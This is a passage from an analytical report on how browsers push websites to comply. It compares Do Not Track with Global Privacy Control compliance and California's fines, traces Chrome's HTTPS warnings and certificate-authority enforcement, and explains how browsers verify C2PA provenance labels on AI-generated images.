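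Events after 2015 are more informative. Once Microsoft had dropped its default, A should have fallen back towards its earlier level, while q stayed low. If the default had been the main obstacle, more companies should then have started to honour the signal, but Twitter stopped honouring it. This favours Narayanan's account, although by 2015 the two sides no longer trusted each other, and that alone could have kept companies away. Global Privacy Control, which attaches a legal duty to a similar signal, allows a more direct test.

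Even without legislation, browsers could penalise companies by blocking their trackers. Mayer told Tene and Hughes that the industry hinted at concessions when browser makers seemed ready to do this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, tried to create that pressure with Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers but spares companies that promise to honour Do Not Track. EFF named one advertising company, Adzerk, that announced support in 2015, but Hoyt found that the idea had not caught on with advertisers. Because people had to install the extension, it probably reached too few of them to matter. Mozilla announced in February 2013 that Firefox would block third-party cookies, but Firefox did not introduce broad protection by default until September 2019, eight months after the W3C had closed its Do Not Track group.

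## Global Privacy Control: the same request with a legal duty behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works almost exactly like Do Not Track. A browser with the setting on adds the header "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request, and scripts on the page can read the same value. A site can still ignore the signal, but California can fine companies that do.

### What the signal requires

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents stop a business from selling or sharing their personal information. Selling means passing it to another company for money or anything else of value. Sharing means passing it on for advertising based on what people do across different companies' sites, whether or not anyone pays. According to *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026), the Act covers companies that earn at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians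 a year, or get at least half their revenue from selling such data.

State regulations make the signal a valid opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which sets out the rules and planned amendments, gives the example of Angela, who sends the signal while logged in to an online shop. The shop must apply her opt-out to her account as well as her browser. If she later logs in on a device that does not send the signal, the shop cannot treat its absence as consent.

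A company has to accept any signal in a commonly used format if the browser makes clear to users that the signal opts them out. Neither condition concerns the browser's default setting, so a company would find it harder to reject the signal for being on by default, as advertisers did with Internet Explorer 10.

The duty is narrower than what many supporters of Do Not Track wanted. A site can still collect data for its own use and send it to "service providers", contractors that may not use it for their own business. Other states have followed California, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counted ten that would require sites to honour GPC or a similar signal by the end of 2025.

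### Other differences from Do Not Track

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, concludes that GPC "succeeds where DNT failed by being legally enforceable". Hardly any large site acted on Do Not Track, while in recent crawls nearly half of the sites with machine-readable responses recorded the GPC opt-out. But the legal duty was not the only difference between the two signals.

Honouring GPC has probably cost companies less income than honouring Do Not Track would have, because fewer people could easily send a GPC signal, and this may explain some of the compliance. Every major browser offered Do Not Track, but Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in GPC setting when California's legislature voted in 2025 to require one, according to Consumer Reports' *Key privacy legislation that would require universal opt-out signals in browsers*. Their users had to install an extension or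 switch to a browser such as Firefox, Brave or DuckDuckGo.

Companies also had better tools. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the advertising trade group, had designed short status codes that tell advertisers whether a visitor has opted out, and many sites use consent-management software that can respond to GPC automatically. The tools are a weaker rival explanation, since the industry built the codes to comply with the CCPA. The law also defined what a site must do, which the Do Not Track working group never agreed on, so a statute that merely ordered companies to "honour Do Not Track" might have achieved much less.

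### What the crawls found

The simplest status code is the IAB's US Privacy String, which has four characters. If a site has told a visitor about the right to opt out and the visitor has not used it, the string might read 1YNN. When the site receives GPC, the third character should change to Y, giving 1YYN.

For *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* (2023), Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues built a browser extension that sends the signal and checks whether the string changes. Of 464 sites with a string, only 54 (12%) opted the user out. They collected the data around August 2022, when the state attorney general's office had already said that companies must honour the signal but nobody had yet visibly enforced that duty.

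In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with an improved version of the extension. They visited 11,708 sites through a Los Angeles internet address in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. On each visit they read three kinds of status record, sent GPC, reloaded the page and read the records again. In separate crawls they looked for a fourth kind, a file in which a site can declare that it supports the signal. About a third of the sites with evidence of selling or sharing data had at least one of these records. In December, 44% of those sites opted the user out in every record they had, compared with 43% in February and 45% in April.

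Rates varied widely by type of record:

| Share opted out after GPC | December 2023 | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie set by OneTrust's consent software | 66% | 67% | 68% |
| US Privacy String | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| Global Privacy Platform (GPP) String, the IAB's newer code | 9% | 13% | 15% |

Some of the failures were mistakes. The publishing-services company Raptive handled the GPP String for 192 of the sites, and one file in its code checked for GPC too late on a new visitor's first page. Raptive fixed the error after Hausladen and colleagues reported it. Counting its sites as compliant raises the April 2024 figure for the GPP String from 15% to 36%. Regulators may therefore get quick results by starting with large publishers and their suppliers, as the study recommends.

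The 45% rate leaves out sites with no readable record. Hausladen and colleagues estimate from traffic figures that the CCPA covered between 4,465 and 5,929 of the sites in the December 2023 crawl. In that crawl, 1,411 sites opted the user out in all their records, so at most 32% of covered sites visibly complied. Others may have complied in ways the software could not detect.

Aziz and Wilson ran four crawls of 7,896 sites from California between August and November 2025. With GPC on, 46.6% of the sites with a US Privacy String set it to opt-out, as did 47.2% of those with a GPP String. The GPP figure is about three times the earlier 15%, but Aziz and Wilson counted a GPP String as opted out if any of three sections showed an opt-out, including one that Hausladen and colleagues did not accept. Raptive's correction probably also explains some of the increase.

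Aziz and Wilson also examined whether opt-outs reached advertisers, and found that 82.7% of advertisers never received a status string in the baseline crawl. These advertisers could still learn of a GPC opt-out from the header, which the browser sends directly to every company that a page contacts. Depending on how the researchers opted out, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit), but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether. The study had just one crawl without an opt-out, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction was ordinary variation between visits.

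### The webXray audit

The company webXray measured cookies instead of status strings. In March 2026 it tested 7,587 sites popular in California, each with and without GPC, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). Of these sites, 55% set advertising cookies despite the opt-out. Google's cookies still appeared 86% of the time, Meta's 69% and Microsoft's 50%. webXray said this could point to "industrial-scale noncompliance" (quoted in CalMatters, 2026).

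All three companies disputed the findings in statements to 404 Media for *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*. The audit firm also has a commercial interest in the result. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that the firm, headed by a former Google privacy engineer, sells its software to lawyers looking for privacy violations and to businesses checking their own compliance.

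The CCPA does not restrict cookies, so finding one does not establish a violation. A site can set an advertising cookie and still comply if it doesn't sell or share the data, or if the advertiser acts only as a service provider. Contracts with service providers are private, so an outside auditor can't check them. A cookie that identifies a returning visitor is still a good reason for a regulator to ask what the company does with it.

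### Why the rates are hard to compare

| Study | Data collected | Sites counted | What counted as honouring GPC | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmeck and colleagues | 2022 | 464 with a US Privacy String | String shows opt-out | 12% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | 2023–24 | 3,226 to 3,566 with evidence of selling or sharing and a status record | Every record shows opt-out | 43–45% |
| Aziz and Wilson | 2025 | 1,310 with a US Privacy String | String shows opt-out | 47% |
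| webXray | 2026 | 7,587 popular sites | No advertising cookie | 45% |

The last three rates are close largely by coincidence. A site could change its string to 1YYN and go on selling data, and the first three studies would count it as a success. Another could stop selling data but keep its cookies, and webXray would count it as a failure. Like a P3P policy, the string is the site's own statement, and software cannot check whether it is true.

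The US Privacy String alone gives the most consistent series: 12% in 2022, 39% to 46% in the three crawls of 2023 and 2024, and 47% in 2025. The samples differ, and the IAB retired the string in January 2024, so sites that still have one may be those that neglect their privacy software. But a rise from 12% to around 40% is too large to dismiss. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan and Birrell, 2023), which used a fixed list of 25,000 sites, also found that the number of sites respecting the signal rose in the year to November 2023.

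In August 2022, California issued its first fine for ignoring GPC, and voter-approved amendments to the CCPA took effect the following January. The increase therefore fits the view that enforcement matters, but nobody can separate the fine's effect from the effects of the amendments or better software. The rate has hardly moved since early 2024.

A duty to display AI labels would be much easier to check. Anyone can open a social network and see whether a labelled picture appears with its label, but only the companies involved know whether they have sold someone's data.

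### Fines and what they cost

The first case was against the cosmetics chain Sephora. The attorney general's list of examples in Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, then has nothing until the health publisher Healthline in July 2025. California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigative sweep later that year, and cases have since become much more frequent:

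| Date | Company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply, a rural retailer | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports, a ticketing company | $1.10 million |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million |
| November 2026 | Polaris, a vehicle maker | $910,986 |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million |

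Several of these cases also involved other violations. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) alleged that FedEx had falsely stated that it did not sell or share personal information (CalPrivacy, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). At Polaris, the agency saw a "Decline All" button trigger a Meta tracking pixel. The joint investigation of Polaris also led to Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law (De la Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026).

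The fines are small for the largest companies. Disney's annual revenue is more than $90 billion, so it takes in the amount of its $2.75 million penalty roughly every quarter of an hour. Most of that revenue doesn't depend on selling data, and no company has published what it earns from visitors who send GPC, so a break-even figure is more useful. The penalties in the table total about $11.8 million over a little more than four years. If all of the roughly 4,200 sites where webXray found advertising cookies had broken the law throughout, the average penalty would be about $2,800 a site, or less than $700 a year. Any site that earned more than that each year from the data of Californians who sent the signal would have gained more than the average site lost in fines.

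In the terms used for P3P, the penalty F is now over a million dollars in most cases, but the probability p of incurring it is still very low for an ordinary site. PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* reports an estimate of $5.8 billion for the sites' total liability. They would owe that much only if the state fined every one of them, at an average of about $1.4 million, which is close to what companies have actually paid.

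The average understates the risk for well-known companies, which regulators are more likely to investigate. It also leaves out the cost of the orders that come with the fines. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and phones. According to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), the clothing company Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine. The order also requires it to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising companies until it can certify compliance. For a company that relies on targeted advertising, such an order could cost far more than the fine.

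All these cases are against companies whose sites and services people use directly. None is against Google, Meta or Microsoft over the advertising cookies that webXray counted.

### AB 566: a duty on the browser

To let more people send the signal, California also enacted AB 566, the California Opt Me Out Act, in October 2025. From January 1, 2027, a business may not develop or maintain a browser that lacks a setting for sending an opt-out signal. The setting must be "easy for a reasonable person to locate and configure" (statute reproduced in GovBuddy, *AB 566*, 2025), and the browser maker must explain publicly how the signal works and what it is meant to do. Writing for CalPrivacy, the bill's sponsor, Mahoney calls it the first such law in the country and says it applies to browsers on both computers and phones (*California's Opt Me Out Act*, 2026).

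The Act does not require browsers to turn the signal on or to ask users about it. Like the V-chip law, it only requires the feature to be available. In the survey by Zimmeck and colleagues, 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on, but saying so in a survey takes no effort. Charatan and Birrell cite an experiment on website opt-outs in which 1.4% of people opted out through a link at the bottom of the page and 12.2% through a visible banner. Many more people would probably use GPC if browsers offered the choice during set-up than if they put a switch in the privacy menu, though either might count as easy to locate.

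The Act also protects browser makers that provide the setting from liability when a business that receives the signal breaks the privacy law. Without this protection, they might worry about being blamed for thousands of sites they do not control. The wording is less clear about Google, which makes Chrome and also runs advertising services that receive the signal. Reading the clause as excusing Google's own violations would be odd, but the text does not explicitly rule that out.

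An early version of the bill also covered mobile operating systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. Mozilla and Brave, whose browsers already offered GPC, supported it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it. By June 2025 the bill no longer covered operating systems, probably because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 3048, in September 2024. He had objected specifically to a mandate on operating systems and argued that developers should settle such design questions before regulators did. In September 2025 the Senate also removed browser engines, the software that several browsers can share, and added the liability protection, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). The Act will therefore provide no new setting for people who use a shop's app instead of its website.

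The deadline has changed what the largest browsers offer. According to *Lepiej późno niż wcale?* (Marteklas, 2026), Microsoft began rolling out a built-in GPC option in Edge in October 2026, with Chrome following. Chrome's switch will probably appear only where the law requires it (Cubbins, 2026, *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*). Apple does not appear to have announced a setting for Safari.

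On December 4, 2026, the agency opened a formal consultation on new rules for the signal. CalPrivacy (2026) proposes to name GPC in the rules and to require businesses to honour a signal before they deploy the technologies they use to sell or share data. This would address the kind of error that Raptive made. A page loads its parts one after another, so a tracker that loads before the consent software can collect data before the site processes the opt-out. GPC arrives with the first request, so a site has no technical reason to delay the opt-out. Comments are due by January 20, 2027, so browsers will have to offer the setting before the agency has finished its rules.

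Researchers measured all the compliance rates above while the most popular browsers had no built-in way to send the signal. If many Chrome users turn the signal on, each site that honours GPC will lose more income, and the fines that now persuade some companies to comply may no longer be enough.

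## HTTPS warnings: a browser that penalises a missing credential

In 2013 only 14% of the million most-visited websites supported HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, HTTP, according to Google (2023). By about 2020 it carried 95% to 99% of the pages people opened in Chrome. The US government ordered its own agencies to adopt HTTPS, but no statute made ordinary websites do so. Over the same years, browsers went from rewarding sites that had a credential to warning people about sites that lacked one. This is the strongest case of user-side software changing what publishers do without a law requiring it.

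### How a browser checks a certificate

HTTPS stops anyone on the network between a browser and a site from reading or altering the traffic. It also lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right site, and for this the site needs a certificate, a small signed file that ties a domain name such as example.com to a cryptographic key. An issuer, known as a certificate authority, first makes the applicant prove that it controls the domain. When someone opens the site, the browser runs five checks:

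1. The issuer's signature on the certificate is genuine, and the site holds the private key that goes with it.
2. The issuer is on the browser's trust list. The key that signed the certificate usually has a certificate of its own, called an intermediate, so the browser follows the chain of signatures until it reaches a "root" on the list.
3. The domain in the certificate matches the one in the address bar.
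4. The certificate has not expired.
5. Nobody has revoked it. Browser makers send out lists of certificates that browsers must no longer accept.

If any check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the site. Software can make all five checks by itself, partly because the certificate only ties a key to a domain. It doesn't certify that the domain's owner is honest.

For years, browsers showed a full-page warning for a site whose certificate had expired the day before, but loaded a site with no encryption normally. They could hardly treat a missing certificate as an error when most sites had none.

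### From a padlock to "Not secure"

Netscape's browser marked encrypted sites with a padlock in the 1990s. HTTPS was so rare then that Internet Explorer at one point showed an alert when a site used it.

A padlock icon protects people only if they notice when it is missing, but Chromium Blog (2016), published by the project that develops Chrome's code, cited studies in which users did not take the absence of a "secure" icon as a warning. It also said that people stop noticing warnings they see too often. Chrome's developers therefore decided to label unencrypted pages explicitly, starting with the few where the risk was greatest.

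| Date | Chrome page loads over HTTPS | What Chrome did about unencrypted pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 30–45% | No warning |
| January 2017 | More than half on desktop | "Not secure" if the page asked for a password or card number |
| July 2018 | Over 68% on Windows and Android, over 78% on Mac and Chrome OS (February) | "Not secure" on every page |
| October 2018 | No separate figure | Red "Not secure" once the user typed into a form |
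| About 2020 | 95–99% | No change |
| October 2026 | About 97% to over 99% on public sites (2025) | Asks permission before loading the page |

*A secure web is here to stay* (Google, 2018) gives the 2018 shares, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives those for 2015, 2020 and 2025. Firefox also began warning about passwords on unencrypted pages in early 2017.

Starting with a few pages mattered even more outside the United States. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues report that 63% of American page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in February 2017, compared with 36% in Japan. If Chrome had marked every unencrypted page that month, Americans would have seen the label on 37% of the pages they opened and Japanese users on 64%.

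### How much the warnings achieved

The warnings cannot explain the first half of the rise, because more than half of Chrome's desktop page loads already used HTTPS before the first label appeared. Several other changes were under way:

- Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, blames technical complexity and poor economic incentives for the earlier delay, and Let's Encrypt reduced both the work and the price.
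- Publishing platforms such as Squarespace added HTTPS for the sites they hosted, whose owners had to do little or nothing.
- Browsers restricted some new features to encrypted pages, which gave large sites a reason to switch.
- Google's search engine ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher, though Google itself called this "a very lightweight signal".

Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and the platforms, and its growth among large sites to public demand and the restricted features. Their study ended within weeks of the first warnings, so it provided little evidence about the warnings' effect.

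Their scans of about a million sites do offer one hint that Google's plan to label unencrypted sites encouraged HTTPS adoption. The share of sites supporting HTTPS rose from 30% in April 2016 to 34% in October and 40% in February 2017, or about 0.6 percentage points a month in the first period and 1.8 in the second. Google announced the plan in September 2016, just before growth sped up. But Let's Encrypt was also expanding, the list of sites kept changing, and there were only three scans.

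Later growth is just as hard to attribute to the warnings. HTTPS use on desktop rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016, before any labels appeared. From February 2018 to about 2020, the HTTPS share on Windows rose from 68% to around 95%, roughly 13 points a year. The pace hardly changed, although the remaining sites were presumably those with the least interest in switching. The warnings may have kept growth from slowing, but without a comparison group of sites that had no warnings, nobody can say how much they contributed.

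The warnings and the free certificates probably depended on each other. A site owner has a reason to switch when losing visitors to a warning would be worse than buying and installing a certificate. In 2013, a hobbyist had to pay for a certificate, and browsers didn't warn visitors if the site lacked one. By late 2018, certificates were available for free, and Chrome marked sites without one "Not secure" on every visit. Without free certificates, many small sites would have had to pay or accept the label.

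### Asking before the page loads

After 2020 the share of encrypted page loads barely changed, even though every unencrypted page carried the label. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic was to pages that could not get a certificate. A home router's settings page, for example, has an address such as 192.168.0.1, which millions of households use for different devices, so no issuer can verify who owns it. On Linux, excluding such private addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97%.

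Other sites used HTTP only for an instant, to redirect visitors to an encrypted page. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, point out that a browser never has time to label such a redirect, although an attacker can exploit it. Their most serious criticism is that people see the label only after the connection has exposed their data.

Since October 2026, Chrome by default has asked all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site, though they can turn this off. The option had existed since 2022, but people had to switch it on. In April 2026, Google turned it on for more than a billion users who had chosen stronger protection.

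Google worked to keep the warning rare. Chrome exempts private addresses and does not ask again about a site the user has approved unless two weeks pass without a visit. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early figures showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. In the year before the change, Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic. Many could switch to HTTPS fairly easily but had never got round to it.

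### How browsers police the issuers

A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Any issuer on the trust list can technically sign a certificate for any domain, so one careless issuer could let a criminal impersonate a bank that has never used that issuer.

Certificate Transparency exposes such mistakes. Issuers submit certificates to public logs, which return signed timestamps, and Chrome rejects a public certificate without them. A bank can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it did not request. *Mission Accomplished?* (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, 2017) lists Certificate Transparency among the protections engineers added to the web after attackers compromised certificate authorities.

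In 2015 these logs helped Google discover that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created a certificate for google.com without permission. After further failures by Symantec, Chrome stopped accepting its old certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018. Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established issuer, in November 2024.

In the most recent example, the Indian issuer eMudhra generated the private keys for eight intermediate certificates with almost no randomness, so outsiders could work them out and forge a certificate for any website. A researcher called Wayne proved this by using each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne", according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

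Google received the report at 18:05 UTC on Saturday, October 17, 2026, and blocked the keys in Chrome the same day. Mozilla received it at 20:06 and had finished blocking the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, without users having to update or restart the browser, as Jackson recounts in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Apple blocked them on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. But many other programs don't check revocation lists and kept trusting the compromised certificates until someone updated the software. A law that requires devices to check signatures would also need to cover updates to their trust lists, because a device with an old list can accept forgeries as genuine.

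Google then restricted eMudhra's remaining root because, according to the Chrome Root Program in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, eMudhra could not convincingly show that its other keys were safe. Chrome rejects certificates from that root if their earliest log timestamp is later than November 16, 2026. Older certificates still work, so existing customers have time to move. eMudhra cannot backdate a certificate to get round the rule because the timestamps come from the logs. The company has announced that it is leaving the global certificate business.

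A careless certificate authority therefore runs a much greater risk than a site with a false P3P policy did. Its certificates are in public logs, and it can lose its whole business, since few sites will buy a certificate that Chrome rejects. Readers of C2PA labels also depend on a trust list, so whoever runs that list will need similar powers.

### What people made of the badges

Browsers once displayed a company's name beside the web address if its site had an extended-validation (EV) certificate. The issuer first checked the company's legal identity, which took days or weeks and made the certificate more expensive than an ordinary one. Customers were supposed to notice if a fake PayPal page lacked the name "PayPal, Inc."

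In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested this by removing the name for a random 1% of Chrome users and comparing them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of browsers.

| Behaviour on EV sites, January 2019 | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on which users submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Card-number suggestions that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
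| Pages left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Pages on which users opened the security panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People clicked on the larger badge more often, perhaps by accident, but few did anything in the panel that opened. After a correction for the number of tests, one of the 20 most-visited EV sites had a statistically significant drop in visits when the name disappeared.

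The experiment covered genuine sites that people had chosen to visit, so it corresponds to a fake that matches the real site in everything but the badge. A missing name might help someone who already doubts a page. The researchers also ran a survey in which some people saw a PayPal or HSBC login page with the wrong country beside the company's name. No more than 8% in any group mentioned the country, and the change did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt about logging in. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

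In September 2018, Chrome dropped the word "Secure" from encrypted pages and left only the padlock, a change covered in Threatpost's *Google Starts Labeling All HTTP Sites as ‘Not Secure’*. Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar in autumn 2019.

People did notice the padlock, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants understood exactly what it meant, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites*. Many took it as a sign that the site was trustworthy, but nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also use HTTPS. In September 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock on desktop computers with a "tune" icon, a pair of sliders often used to represent settings. Helme's *It's been a really long time coming* lists Google's reasons, the first being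 that the new icon does not imply "trustworthy".

Some arithmetic shows why the padlock lost its value as a clue to honesty. Seeing one should multiply the odds that a site is honest by

P(padlock | honest site) ÷ P(padlock | fraudulent site)

Suppose 40% of honest sites and 5% of fraudulent ones have a padlock. Honest sites are then eight times as likely to have one, so the padlock is a useful clue to honesty even though it certifies only encryption. If 98% of both have one, visitors can't use it to tell them apart. Free certificates therefore made it reasonable to penalise sites without encryption, but also made the padlock worthless as a sign of honesty. Provenance credentials for pictures could lose their value as a sign of honesty too if they become cheap enough for everyone, including people who stage a scene and photograph it with a signing camera.

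Thompson, Shelton and colleagues recommend interrupting users with warnings rather than reassuring them with badges. In their conference slides, they use the analogy of a car, where a "check engine" light is more useful than one that reads "engine OK".

### One company's rules

Some site owners objected to Google's role. The software developer Dave Winer, who kept publishing over HTTP on principle, said Google was a guest on the web and "guests don't make the rules" (quoted in WP Tavern's *Google Chrome Rolls Out “Not Secure” Warning for Plain HTTP Sites*). A harmless site that hadn't changed in 15 years could carry a warning because a browser maker had changed its policy.

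Chrome's requirements continue to rise. From March 15, 2027, it intends to show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on an issuer's P-256 key, an older type, as part of Google's preparations for attacks by quantum computers. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced the change on December 3, giving affected sites just over three months to replace their certificates. California gave browser makers almost 15 months to add a single privacy setting. Browser makers can act much faster than legislators, but site owners who disagree with Chrome's policy cannot vote on it or appeal to a court.

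### Why the penalty worked, and whether it would work for pictures

Browsers could penalise a missing certificate because they could verify certificates themselves, almost any public site could get one free, and Chrome made its warnings stricter only as they became rarer. Internet Explorer's cookie rule, by contrast, penalised missing P3P policies even though the browser could not check whether the policies it received were true.

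AI provenance labels can meet the first condition in part, because a browser can verify a signature on a picture. The second is much harder to meet. A website owner can add a certificate at any time, but a photograph taken without a signed record from the camera can never acquire one. Even if every new camera and image generator attached a label, billions of honest pictures would remain without one. Others would lose their labels in transit, and the people who post them may not know this or be able to restore the labels.

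A browser that marked every unlabelled picture "origin unknown" would therefore put warnings on most of what people see, which Chrome avoided doing in 2015. Chrome's first step, labelling only pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, is a better model. A browser could warn about a missing label only where labels are already normal and a fake would do real harm, for instance when a picture is credited to a news agency that signs all its photographs.

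## What a browser must do to read an AI provenance label

A browser can check a provenance label with much the same cryptography it uses for a web certificate, provided that the label is still in the file and still matches the picture. The browser gets a certificate straight from a site's server and checks it on arrival, but a label travels inside a picture that may pass through an editing program, a messaging app and a social network before anyone sees it.

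### From the generator to the browser

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a photograph of a flooded high street. The generator labels the picture using C2PA, which takes its name from the industry group that maintains the standard, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the generator produces a signed record called a manifest:

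1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, known as assertions. One says that the generator created the file, and includes a source-type field with the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the term for the output of an AI model.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out a few parts such as the manifest itself.
3. It lists the assertions and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the signer, which is normally the company behind the generator and not the person who typed the prompt.
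4. It embeds the manifest in the file.

Some generators also hide a watermark in the pixels. If the user later crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second manifest that describes the crop and refers to the first.

A browser works through the same steps in reverse. It finds the manifest, computes the hash again and compares the result with the signed one. It then checks the signature and certificate much as it would a website's, except that it uses C2PA's own trust list and asks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Only then is the source-type field worth showing to anyone. The browser can reach one of several verdicts:

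| What the browser finds | What it can tell the user |
|---|---|
| No manifest | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| A manifest whose hash does not match | Someone or something has changed the file since signing |
| A good signature from an issuer that is not on the trust list | An unknown party made these statements |
| A good signature, a trusted issuer, source type "AI model" | A named company states that its AI system made the picture |
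| A good signature, a trusted issuer, source type "camera" | A named company states that its camera took the picture |

Browser makers could use a free library that Google released in August 2026 instead of writing this software from scratch. It does the whole check on the user's device, so the picture never has to go to a server. *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026) reports that the same code runs in nearly 40 Google products, which have used it on tens of billions of AI-generated files.

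The harder problem arises before the file reaches the browser, because social networks usually resize and re-encode uploaded pictures. The result looks the same to a person, but most of its bytes are different, so the hash no longer matches. Even if the network kept the original manifest, the browser's check would fail, and the browser could not tell harmless resizing from forgery. To keep the label working, the network has to sign a new manifest that records the resizing and refers to the generator's. Platforms without C2PA support routinely remove or corrupt the data instead, according to C2PA's guidance for developers.

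### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that the protected parts of the file are unchanged, but not that the signer's statements are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

Someone could, for instance, use a camera that signs its photos to photograph a fake picture on a screen. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution addresses this by recording whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image, but no sensor can detect whether the people in front of it are acting.

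Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, in which a false label makes a real photograph look synthetic. A politician caught on camera would benefit from a label indicating AI involvement, even if AI had only retouched part of the sky. The report therefore recommends showing where the picture was edited, which takes more space than a small badge.

A browser must also distinguish signed statements from unsigned ones. Pictures have carried unsigned metadata about their origin for decades, and anyone can edit it. If a browser displayed both kinds the same way, a forger could edit the unsigned metadata without having to forge a signature.

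Even the statement that a file is unchanged needs some care. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, carried out what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found no fault with the underlying cryptography, but several with the rules for using it:

- The hash may leave out some information, such as a photograph's location, so that people can remove it for privacy. A false location can then appear beside a valid signature.
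- Validators, the programs that check manifests, could not reliably detect a changed date of signing.
- Validators that had passed C2PA's own certification sometimes disagreed about the same file. One called it valid and another invalid.
- Some signed files stopped validating although nobody had touched them. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed in January 2025 and failed a year later.

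The disagreements matter most for a duty to read labels, because two browsers could both comply and show opposite results for the same picture. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their findings are less damaging for a label saying that AI made a picture, because that statement doesn't depend on the picture's date or location. They also report that version 2.3 of the specification and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone include some of their suggested changes, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, resolves none of their concerns.

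### The trust list and the conformance programme

C2PA's trust list does the same job as a browser's list of certificate authorities. C2PA first used an interim list, which it froze on January 1, 2026. The list that replaced it is part of a conformance programme that C2PA launched in June 2025, according to *Raising the bar for trust* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard.

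The C2PA programme covers products that write manifests, products that read them, and the companies that issue certificates. To conform, products that read manifests must consult the official list. Files signed under the interim list remain valid under the older rules, but C2PA encourages software makers to display them differently. A browser therefore has to handle both kinds of label and explain the difference to users who are probably unfamiliar with either.

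Certificates also state how well a product protects its signing keys, with two assurance levels so far. The Pixel 10's camera app reached the higher level. Lynch and Hanna attribute this partly to a security chip that holds the keys (*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, 2025). Young and colleagues want validators to treat a label from a poorly secured device as weaker evidence. They argue that an ordinary offline camera cannot support high confidence without protected hardware of this kind.

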